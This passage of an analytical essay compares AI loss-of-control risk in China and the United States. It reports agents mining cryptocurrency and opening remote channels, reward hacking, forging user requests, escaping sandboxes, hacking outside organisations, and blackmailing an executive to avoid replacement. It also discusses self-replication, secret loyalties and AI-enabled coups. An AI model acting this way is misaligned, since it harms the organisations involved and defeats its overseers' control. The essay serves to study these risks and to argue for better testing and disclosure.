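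Some Chinese officials see American models as the dangerous ones. CNA reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. His warning is broader than loss of control, because it covers hacking in general, including by people who use the models as intended. But China has as much reason as the United States to worry about AI that another country governs.

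### A regime that keeps control

An AI system that does exactly what a dictator wants is aligned by the usual standard, but it could be a disaster for everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. It focuses on future systems that would surpass the best human experts in skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

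Davidson and colleagues start from the observation, in the summary of their report *AI-enabled coups*, that even dictators rely on others to keep power. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and these people can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this limit on rulers, and Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it might help someone take over.

The simplest way to seize power with AI is to build an AI workforce that is loyal only to the head of the institution that runs it. A general who ordered an army of such systems to surround parliament would not have to persuade any officers to obey. Another way is to give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. An engineer or a security chief might do this to a model that everyone else believed was serving the state, so this method could be used against a dictator as well as by one. Finally,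 a few people might have access to much more powerful AI than anyone else, and use it to plan and carry out a coup before others could respond.

In an existing dictatorship, the first of these would not require a coup, because the ruler already commands the institutions and would only have to replace the people in them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why this matters. It argues that states have treated people tolerably well because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, and because states need people's work. If AI does most of the work, the second reason disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. AI could also give the state unprecedented influence over its citizens' culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for them to organise against it.

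Authoritarian states are more exposed to this than democracies, because they already lack meaningful elections, and their need for workers, soldiers and taxpayers is much of what still restrains them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most murderous regimes of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated regime might survive that failure.

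However, Kulveit and colleagues do not think the ruler necessarily wins. Companies and states that keep humans in charge of decisions may lose out to rivals that leave decisions to AI, until people everywhere permanently lose their influence. A dictator who automated his government might have complete power for a while and then find that he was no longer making the decisions, even without any AI system acting against him. That would be passive loss of control.

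Anthropic has applied the fear of entrenched dictatorship to China. Its paper *2028* (2026) says that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens "at unprecedented scale" and to change the balance of power among nations. The company concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The paper describes two versions of 2028, one in which the United States leads China by 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules, and another in which it has no such lead. To secure the lead, Anthropic proposes measures including tighter controls on chip exports to China.

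These controls would also help Anthropic's business. The company sells access to closed models, and Tom's Hardware reports that many users have moved to cheaper models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Tang and Hu (2026) accuse Anthropic of self-interest in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Criticism has also come from outside the Chinese state. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's policy papers to religious dogma, held with great confidence and little willingness to consider contrary evidence.

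The prediction about repression is still plausible. Davidson and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues do not sell chatbots, and their arguments lead to similar worries about what powerful AI would do for a ruler. The remedy is more doubtful. Davidson and colleagues think that AI-enabled coups could happen in established democracies, and that the most likely plotters include the leaders of frontier AI projects as well as heads of state and military officials. If two or three American companies held a lead of one or two years over China, a few people would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, so keeping AI from one dictator could make it easier for another to emerge elsewhere. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad and lasting political outcome as high under an American national project, and lower if things continue roughly as now.

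### Replacing the people who could refuse

This view, which concerns AI that serves a regime too well, is compatible with the weak-link view, which concerns AI that escapes a regime's control. A ruler who uses AI to entrench himself also makes an escape more likely.

Suppose an interior ministry replaces several thousand officials with AI agents that read reports, pick out suspects and order arrests. The ruler does this because the officials sometimes leaked, delayed or refused. But those officials would have been the first to notice if the system began arresting the wrong people, or gave itself access to the army's network. Some would have kept quiet, as Drexel and Kelley expect. A few might have told a superior or disconnected a machine. Once they are gone, the ruler has to rely on other AI systems to tell him whether the first ones are working, and these may have the same faults.

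A reader makes a similar point in a comment on *AI-enabled coups* on the discussion site LessWrong. The reader argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to keep it in check, so the attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The reader adds that if the AI did hand power to the person who asked for it, that would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

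Alignment therefore reduces one danger and can worsen the other, because a system that reliably obeys its operators is less likely to escape them but more useful to a dictator. The worst case for the rest of the world may be a system that is reliable enough for a ruler to hand his government over to it, but has a flaw that appears only later. Nobody would be left to warn him, and he would have no good way to tell the system apart from one that would keep obeying him.

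How soon this could happen depends on how many officials AI can replace. A ruler who automates the censorship office but keeps human generals still has people around him who can say no. He would also have reason to go slowly, since removing thousands of armed or well-connected people could easily provoke the coup he fears.

### The questions that divide them

The same person can hold more than one of these views. Amodei thinks that the leading companies should slow down and also that democracies must stay ahead of dictatorships. Chinese officials say that AI is governable and also that its evolution may exceed human control. The disagreements are easier to see as six separate questions, although few of the people involved address all six, and some of the answers below are only implied by their arguments.

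Outsiders can already investigate some of these questions, such as whether Chinese models behave like Western ones. Others are about events with no close precedent, such as a civil war in a country with frontier AI. There is no safe way to test MIRI's central claim, that nobody could control a superintelligence.

| Question | Authoritarian states are the weak link | The danger is the same everywhere | A capable state can manage it, or it has not arrived | A regime that keeps control is worse |
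|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the models fail alike? | Not necessarily: developers in a hurry to catch up take more risks | Yes: nobody knows how to align very capable systems | Perhaps not yet: Chinese models may be too weak to show the worst faults | A model that obeys a dictator is dangerous even if it never fails |
| Would the state admit a failure? | No: officials hide bad news and censors hide accidents | Perhaps not, but after a superintelligence escaped it would be too late to matter | Regulators would learn of it through security assessments and outside testing | Less likely as AI replaces the officials who could report it |
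| Do rules bind developers? | Not enough to make up for a poor safety culture | Not while countries and companies are racing | Yes: Beijing has already delayed a whole industry's products | They may bind developers, but not the ruler |
| Would harm cross borders? | Yes, as it did from Chernobyl | Yes: a superintelligence would threaten everyone | Yes, and American models may threaten China | Yes, mainly by changing the balance of power |
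| Does political upheaval matter? | Yes: a government that handles crises badly would make a failure worse | Not much: a stable government would fail too | Yes: AI that stirs up unrest is one of the party's main fears | Yes: AI could make a coup easier, or make a dictator impossible to remove |
| Can outsiders act? | Yes: the United States can extend its lead | Only with a worldwide agreement to halt | Yes, through dialogue that includes China, but not by holding it back | Anthropic says yes, with export controls, but these do nothing about coups at home |

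## Whether Chinese models misbehave as Western ones do

Chinese models misbehave in many of the same ways as American ones. Engineers at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi have described agents that cheated on tasks, and some of those agents also damaged the computers they ran on or did things nobody had asked for. There is much less evidence on whether Chinese models misbehave more often than American ones.

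The similarity isn't surprising, because companies in both countries train agents by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task in a sandbox, software scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the score depends on whether the program then passes its tests. An agent that copies a published fix scores as well as one that works out the fix for itself, and copying is often easier, so training can reinforce copying. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that machine-learning systems have long found unexpected shortcuts like this.

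### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on Alibaba's ROME agent, describes the most alarming Chinese case. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about the servers on which ROME was being trained. The alerts flagged attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and some traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside hacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. ROME had diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a remote-access channel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside internet address.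 The prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

ROME's behaviour was a control failure but fell short of loss of control. The developers describe the harm as wasted computing power, higher costs, and legal and reputational risk. The remote-access channel could have been more serious by letting an outsider past the company's defences.

It is not clear why ROME did it. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools, but mining cryptocurrency does not obviously help fix a bug. A malicious software package in one of the training tasks could also have led to the mining. The logs show the agent starting the steps that caused the traffic, which makes an outside break-in unlikely, but they do not show what prompted it to start. The developers analysed their logs statistically and sorted the problems into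 categories, but they do not report how often ROME did something like this, so it could have been in one episode in a hundred or one in a million.

Afterwards the developers built practice tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing job that nudged the agent towards altering protected system files. They trained ROME on examples of safe behaviour in these tasks, but still described current models as "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

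ROME could also have picked up faults from an American model during training. Before reinforcement learning, its developers trained it on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of recorded agent behaviour generated with stronger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude. Nothing suggests that the mining came from Claude.

### Cheating during training

DeepSeek has published more detail about everyday misbehaviour. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote, describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One unit of the platform creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has run about 380,000 at once.

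In the paper, "Agent execution is untrustworthy" is a design assumption, one of seven properties of agents' work that the platform has to handle. Huang and colleagues mean that an agent may corrupt files, use up resources or disrupt other work on the same machines, so engineers should build the system to withstand it. But the line attracted attention, and Catherine Thorbecke called it a blunt warning in her Korea Times column.

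Agents on DeepSeek's platform searched its files and communication channels for leftover answers, and some tried to forge requests from the user. After DeepSeek restricted access to those files and channels, an agent tried to get around the restrictions and damaged the file system badly enough to force a shutdown. Other agents looked outside the sandbox for existing solutions to copy.

Some of the damage was accidental. One agent crashed the core of an operating system by running an ordinary text search over too many files. Another was supposed to attack a separate machine in a security exercise, but ran the commands on its own machine and crashed it.

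Huang and colleagues do not give rates either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on one of its models, says its engineers "frequently" saw agents attempt reward hacking or unintentionally crash their environment. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their access controls solve only part of the problem. They add that checking the final output does not establish that an agent solved a task as intended.

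Other Chinese companies have found the same fault. Xiaomi's engineers noticed that their MiMo model tended to reward hack in early experiments, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). They turned those cases into training examples to discourage it, cleaned up the tasks and audited the agents' behaviour. The engineers still found many kinds of cheating that they had not seen during training and that their clean-up had missed.

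*The Verification Horizon* (2026) comes closer to measuring the problem. It describes an automated review of how an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo carried out software tasks. The review recorded how often each suspicious behaviour occurred and how strongly it was associated with passing the tests. During later training, a monitor reduced the agent's reward when its behaviour matched a high-risk pattern. This should discourage the shortcuts the monitor recognises, but Xiaomi's experience suggests that there will be others.

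American models do this too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the written reasoning of OpenAI models that decided to cheat during training. In one example, a model works out that the tests check only what its program returns, decides to skip the real work and report success, and ends with "Let's hack."

These accounts can't settle which country's models cheat more, because a company that looks harder for cheating will find more of it. DeepSeek may have published more examples because its engineers looked more carefully. The accounts do show that several of China's leading developers know about the problem and are working on it. This is some evidence that they care about safety, but a developer that cared only about performance would also want to fix reward hacking, because it makes models worse at their tasks.

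### Kimi K3 and the open sandbox

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research firm, announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped its sandbox during a cybersecurity test, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The model reached the internet and looked up the answers.

Frontier thought that both the model and the sandbox were at fault. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* quotes Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, as saying that the firm had found a leak in the sandbox, but that Kimi had taken advantage of it. This suggested to him that Kimi lacked the internal guardrails of other models. Forkast reports that his colleague Paul Kassianik said Kimi K3 was very good at following a goal "by any means necessary".

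Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, a free toolkit that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes, and the network settings allowed some outgoing traffic, including to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute disagreed about the sandbox, replying that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. The Next Web (2026) also argued that the test was the bigger problem, because if a model can fetch the solution from the internet, a high score measures flaws in the sandbox rather than the model's skill.

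Whether Kimi was at fault depends largely on what the testers had told it. If they had made clear that it had to solve the problems by itself, looking up the answers was reward hacking, regardless of who had left the connection open. If they had said nothing about the internet, Kimi did what most customers would want, since people who ask an agent to fix their software are usually happy for it to read GitHub.

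Singer's claim that other models have better guardrails is harder to support. Giving American models the same task and the same open connection would test it. The Next Web reports that Frontier itself expects any capable model that can run commands on a computer to look for leaks like this, which suggests that Kimi isn't unusual.

He also seems to have combined two separate complaints, that the model cheats and that criminals could misuse it. In The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, he says that the missing guardrails make Kimi "a very good hacking model", which is mainly a worry about misuse. A model that refused to help any hacker could still cheat on a test.

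The American incidents that summer caused more harm. The Straits Times notes that Kimi K3 did not try to break into other organisations' systems, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But Kimi K3 may have been less able to do so, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models.

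The British institute, one of the best-qualified testers in the world, has had a similar experience with American agents. Scientific American describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled their developers' cyber safety filters to measure their maximum capabilities. It also misconfigured some of the prompts by mistake. In some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. The institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test in real time.

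### Giving several models the same test

Comparing models is fairer when they all face the same situation. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where each could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

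Anthropic ran each of these models 100 times, so a difference of one percentage point between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 is not meaningful. The scenario was also contrived to leave a model few other ways to protect itself, and developers have since replaced all of these models. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Western models had a restraint that Chinese ones lacked, since Anthropic's own model was among the worst.

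Concordia AI has compared models repeatedly since 2025. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests models for dangerous capabilities and for safety, then combines the scores into a risk index for each of several dangers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises the first round, reports that the loss-of-control index rose by 50% over a year. This figure tracks the highest score that any model has reached so far. That maximum can never fall, and one bad model can raise it, so the increase does not mean that the typical model became 50% more dangerous.

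Developers' results do not divide neatly by country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in every area, but Concordia singled out Grok, which is also American, for a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk. The scores of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models peaked early and then declined in the indices for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons. The data support the claim that two American companies did better than the rest, but not that American companies in general did.

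Concordia also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. Its report for the first quarter of 2026, announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, was more worrying. It found that safeguards against misuse, such as helping criminals, had improved, while safety against loss of control, in which models misbehave on their own, had stagnated.

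Concordia launched version 2.0 of the monitor in July 2026 and reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Such a large rise in a few months may reflect changes to the test, since new versions often bring harder questions or different scoring. Because the index depends on capability as well as safety, it can also rise when models get more capable, even if they are no more inclined to misbehave.

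Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory, has also compared Chinese and American models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports its tests of eight Chinese and five American models that were available by the end of January 2026. Some problems persisted despite simple remedies. For example, agents that build up memories and tools as they work can learn bad habits from them. Reminding these agents to be safe gave only superficial protection, and reward hacking and the reuse of unsafe tools remained at "non-negligible levels". More reassuringly, taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to make agents less safe.

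Ranking the two countries from this sample is difficult because six of the eight Chinese models are open-weight, while four of the five American ones are closed. A developer that runs its own closed model can add filters around it, which a tester who downloads an open-weight model does not get. Any difference between the countries could therefore come from the difference between open and closed models.

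### Whether they can copy themselves

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B in 50%.

The result attracted a lot of attention, but the experiment had important limits. The researchers ran only ten trials of each model. They told the models to replicate, supplied software that helped them plan and run commands, and ran them on machines that already held their weights. The experiment tested whether a model could copy itself when asked, under favourable conditions, but not whether it would do so unprompted or could find a computer to move to.

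UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides self-replication into stages. On the institute's RepliBench test, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the later ones, copying themselves onto the new computers and keeping access to them. The institute cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world or that it would try.

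In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran a harsher Fudan-style test, in which they limited the available resources and repeatedly threatened the model with termination. They report "dangerous failure modes" in how models acquired resources and tried to survive. This comes closer to testing whether models are inclined to copy themselves, because the threat gives them a reason to do so, but the researchers still had to supply the threat.

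None of this work shows a model escaping into the world and staying there. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, also judged in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that disabling or fooling the monitors that watch agents would be very hard for current models. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if a developer has monitors in place.

Most leading Chinese models have an advantage in copying themselves because they do not need to steal their own weights. An agent running on GLM-5.2 could download the model's weights like anyone else. It would still need computers to run the copy on, and a way to stop people from noticing the copy and switching it off. The models in the British test had trouble with those stages.

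### Training a model to follow the party line

The faults described so far come from training methods that both countries use. Chinese developers also train their models to avoid questions about subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, or to give official answers to them. Some researchers suspect that this training has side effects on unrelated work.

A plausible mechanism is that bad training data on one subject makes a model misbehave on others. In a 2026 Nature paper, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, also appeared in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest about other subjects even when flawed examples made up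 only 1–5% of the training data.

A model trained to make claims about Tiananmen Square that contradict its other training data might learn to say what is convenient on other subjects too. This would matter a great deal for loss of control, because operators rely partly on an agent's reports of what it has done.

But political training may not work like this. A model that declines to discuss Tiananmen Square is not lying, and American developers also train their models to decline many requests. Even a model trained to repeat an official falsehood might learn only something narrow, such as "give this answer to this question". Betley and colleagues used examples that harmed the user, and training on a party-approved paragraph about Taiwan may not affect a model in the same way.

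The best-known direct evidence comes from CrowdStrike, an American security software company. In November 2025 it reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time in ordinary conditions, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

This needs independent confirmation. CrowdStrike suggested political training as a possible explanation but did not test it by training a model with and without the political examples. Mentioning Tibet could also affect the code for other reasons, perhaps because the model has seen fewer examples of good code in such contexts. With dozens of politically sensitive phrases to try, a few are likely to produce a large difference by chance, so the largest difference is a poor guide to the average effect.

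A university laboratory could test whether political training has side effects. It would start with an open-weight model that has had no such training and train two versions, one to follow the party line on a few hundred subjects and the other to decline the same number of harmless questions. If the first version then wrote worse code or lied more about its own work than the second, political training would be the likely cause. Until someone runs this experiment, it is reasonable to treat the side effects as possible but unproven.

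### AI that helps to build AI

Agents' faults matter more if the agents also help develop the next model. Zilan Qian argues that Chinese work on self-improving AI is more advanced than many Westerners think. Chinese companies' technical reports give some support to this argument, and much of the relevant work appears in them under headings such as data synthesis and environment construction.

At DeepSeek, agents build the practice environments in which the company trains other agents because, according to Huang and colleagues, people could not build enough by hand. The company gives the builders rules to follow, and an internal platform checks the quality of their work. It also keeps the builders' accounts separate from those of the agents in training and removes leftover data so that the answers stay out of the finished environment.

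Alibaba used a similar process for ROME. One agent turned material from software projects into ideas for tasks, another built the tasks and their tests, and a third checked whether the tests could be cheated, with help from an outside language model. Other agents then attempted the tasks, and recordings of their attempts became training data. *Let It Flow* reports that this produced 76,000 tasks and recordings. Human experts inspected only a sample of the recordings, with particular attention to doubtful ones. Xiaomi subtitled its report on MiMo-V2.6 *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Towards Self-Improvement*.

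In these examples, AI does a large amount of routine AI development work, while people still choose what to build and how to train it. This is far from a system that improves itself without human involvement. None of the three companies reports what share of its research is now done by AI, so they are hard to compare with their American competitors.

Still, it creates a new way for mistakes to spread. If one agent writes a test that is easy to cheat on and another fails to notice, training on that test will teach the next model to cheat. That model may then write the tests for its successor. Human inspectors can stop this, but they see a smaller share of the work as the number of tasks grows.

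Thorbecke takes Qian's argument as a sign that each country can see little of the risks in what the other is building. In this case, some of the information is public, in long English-language papers about sandboxes and training data.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of this evidence comes from companies and laboratories that publish their work. A model inside a Chinese security ministry would probably have some of the same faults, because anyone who trains agents by reinforcement learning has to deal with reward hacking. If the ministry had adapted a company's open-weight model, its version would also inherit that model's weaknesses, and outsiders could learn something about them by testing the public version.

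It is much harder to infer how often such a model would fail and how soon its operators would notice. One reason to expect slower detection in a secret programme is that it would probably run the model less often. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous behaviour occurs once in every 100,000 runs. On a platform like DeepSeek's, with 3 million sandboxes a day, it would appear about 30 times a day if each sandbox held one run. In a secret programme with 1,000 runs a day, it would appear about once every 100 days, and staff could easily dismiss it as a glitch.

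A secret programme may also lack the defences that caught ROME's mining. Alibaba's developers learned about the mining from an alert by a firewall that the company's cloud business ran, not from their own training data. A programme on an isolated network might have nobody outside the team watching the traffic. But isolation would also make it harder for an agent to reach anything outside the network, and an AI that a ministry used only to sort documents would have little opportunity to do harm.

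Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its risk assessments, so it is probably more careful than laboratories that do not. Unseen state-run models may therefore be less well tested than the public ones, although there is no direct evidence that they are worse.

### A test that could settle it

For models that outsiders can reach, testers could find out whether the Chinese ones misbehave more often. They would give the leading models from both countries the same tasks, software, permissions and instructions. The instructions would state the limits clearly, to avoid another argument like the one over Kimi K3. Some tasks, run in a sandbox that really was closed, would include a tempting shortcut, such as an answer file that the agent had been told not to open. The testers would then count how often each model overstepped.

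If one model overstepped in 2% of runs and another in 4%, the testers would need about 1,100 runs of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They should also compare open-weight models with closed ones. To compare the models themselves, they should first remove the closed models' outer filters, as the British institute did for its own test. They should then repeat the comparison with the filters on, to compare the products that people use.

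Much of what they would need already exists. METR has released Hawk, a free platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government body uses it. China's state-backed academy CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists loss-of-control assessment and secure infrastructure for evaluations among international research priorities. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can test a Chinese model together, but it measured the model's hacking ability, not whether it keeps to its instructions.

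The main weakness of such a test is that a model may recognise it and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Training produces millions of runs that nobody designed as a safety test, so companies could help by publishing how often their agents cheat or overstep in those runs, using a shared definition. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi have already described what went wrong in training and would only have to add how often it happened. But outsiders would have to trust the companies to count honestly.

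## Whether a failure would be reported and admitted

Authoritarian governments have often hidden disasters, and Chinese officials appear to have adjusted accident figures when their promotions depended on them. But three American AI companies were also slow to admit failures in 2026, taking about three months or longer to disclose that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. China now has emergency guidelines for AI and very short deadlines for reporting cyber incidents, but there is little evidence so far of how they work in practice.

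Officials may hide failures from their superiors, as Drexel and Kelley argue, and a government that fears unrest may hide them from the public and from other countries. If an AI agent malfunctioned at a provincial power company in China and the governor covered it up, the central government could not send the engineers best able to stop it. If the central government knew but kept the failure secret, it could send those engineers, but a Korean power company that used the same software would get no warning.

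When a government censors the news, its own officials can deceive it more easily. A minister who doubts a governor's report cannot check it against the local newspaper if the governor controls what the paper prints.

### Chernobyl, Sverdlovsk and SARS

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat the next afternoon, but told neither the wider public nor other governments what had happened. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear power station in Sweden about 1,100 km away. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Other Swedish sites found the same contamination, the wind direction suggested it had come from the Soviet Union, and Swedish diplomats asked the Soviet government for an explanation. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, Soviet television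 broadcast a short statement admitting that there had been an accident.

Secrecy about an earlier accident had made the Chernobyl disaster more likely. The accident, in 1975 at a similar reactor near Leningrad, had pointed to design faults, but the operators at Chernobyl never learned the details. Soviet scientists gave a surprisingly full account of the disaster at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, but they put most of the blame on the operators and played down the design faults.

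The Soviet government kept up a false story for years after an accident in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. In April 1979 a military laboratory there released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory but could not prove it. Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk when the accident happened, acknowledged that the military was responsible only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

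Matthew Meselson and colleagues established the source in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994. They mapped where the victims had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the laboratory to the edge of the city, and livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind on 2 April, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.

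The Soviet cover story for the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak lasted so long partly because the people died in one closed region, whereas Chernobyl's fallout set off detectors abroad. The KGB also removed the hospital records, although two local pathologists kept tissue samples. If a secret military programme lost control of an AI system, the failure could stay hidden in the same way, as long as it did not reach foreign networks.

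Chinese officials concealed the outbreak of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, and it spread to other countries. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002, but provincial officials did not announce the outbreak until 11 February 2003. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, where other guests caught the virus and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

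In early April the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases of SARS. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that one Beijing hospital alone had 60, and Time magazine published his claim. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed both the minister and the mayor. SARS eventually infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774.

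In May 2003 China's government set deadlines of a few hours for reporting public health emergencies. From 2004 hospitals could report infectious diseases online directly to the national disease-control centre, so that local officials could not hold a case back. In 2005 the World Health Organization's members agreed to notify it within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might be an international emergency.

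The reforms helped when Covid-19 emerged, but not enough. Wuhan announced an outbreak on 31 December 2019, about three weeks after the first known patients fell ill. But the New York Times reported in 2020 that local health officials had kept early cases out of the online system. The police also reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues, and Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people.

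These cases show how concealment works but not how common it is, because nobody can count the cover-ups that succeeded and people remember the worst of those that failed.

### Deaths just below the limit

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found indirect signs of concealment in China's accident figures. In 2004 the central government began setting each province "death ceilings", or annual limits on several categories of accidental death. Officials whose province exceeded its ceiling were less likely to be promoted.

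Fisman and Wang compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. Suppose the ceiling for road deaths is 100. Accidents depend partly on luck, so a province that tries hard to stay below 100 will sometimes end the year with 97 deaths and sometimes with 103. Over many provinces and years, about as many should finish just above the ceiling as just below it.

In the real figures, far fewer provinces were just above the ceiling than just below it, in every category. Better safety could have reduced deaths, but it is hard to see how it could have kept so many provinces just under the ceiling, since one bus crash in December might add ten deaths. Manipulation is a much more natural explanation. An official could leave a death out, record it under another category or delay recording it until January. Fisman and Wang cannot tell from their method which of these happened, and they call the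 pattern only "suggestive of manipulation".

The ceilings may also have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell more in provinces that gave municipal officials safety incentives of their own, although more manipulation in those provinces could explain some of the difference. In an interview for the American Economic Association, Fisman said that anyone who sets such targets has to expect officials both to improve safety and to manipulate the numbers. The same problem in AI models is called reward hacking.

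Officials in authoritarian states other than China also withhold or misreport information. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, in *Democracy and Transparency* (2011), found that democracies gave the World Bank more complete economic data than autocracies did. Luis Martínez, in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), tested the accuracy of published data by comparing countries' reported growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night, which a statistics office cannot alter. The same increase in light went with a bigger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies, and Martínez estimated that autocracies overstated their annual growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, a country that actually grew by 2% would report 2.7%.

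These studies are about deaths and economic growth, and an AI failure might be easier or harder to hide. They also compare governments with each other, but private companies control the most advanced AI and have their own reasons to keep failures quiet.

### Three slow disclosures

In 2026, models from three leading American developers broke into other organisations' systems during training or testing. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A Google Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* ("OpenAI's AI agent hacked an Australian government site") on the Ukrainian site bzh.life. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance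 programme.

| Developer | Control failure | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models breached three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest breach |
| Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies | May 2026 | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | Roughly four months |
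| OpenAI | An agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, which told the public on 24 September | About 12 weeks to the government and 14 to the public |

Delays of this length would be very dangerous with a more capable model. If the copies of a self-copying agent doubled every week, one copy would become 4,096 in 12 weeks. None of these models is known to have done anything like that.

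The delays also have different causes. OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for about the first eight of the 12 weeks, then knew for the other four without telling Australia. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period, and shortening the first required better monitoring.

### The Medicare breach

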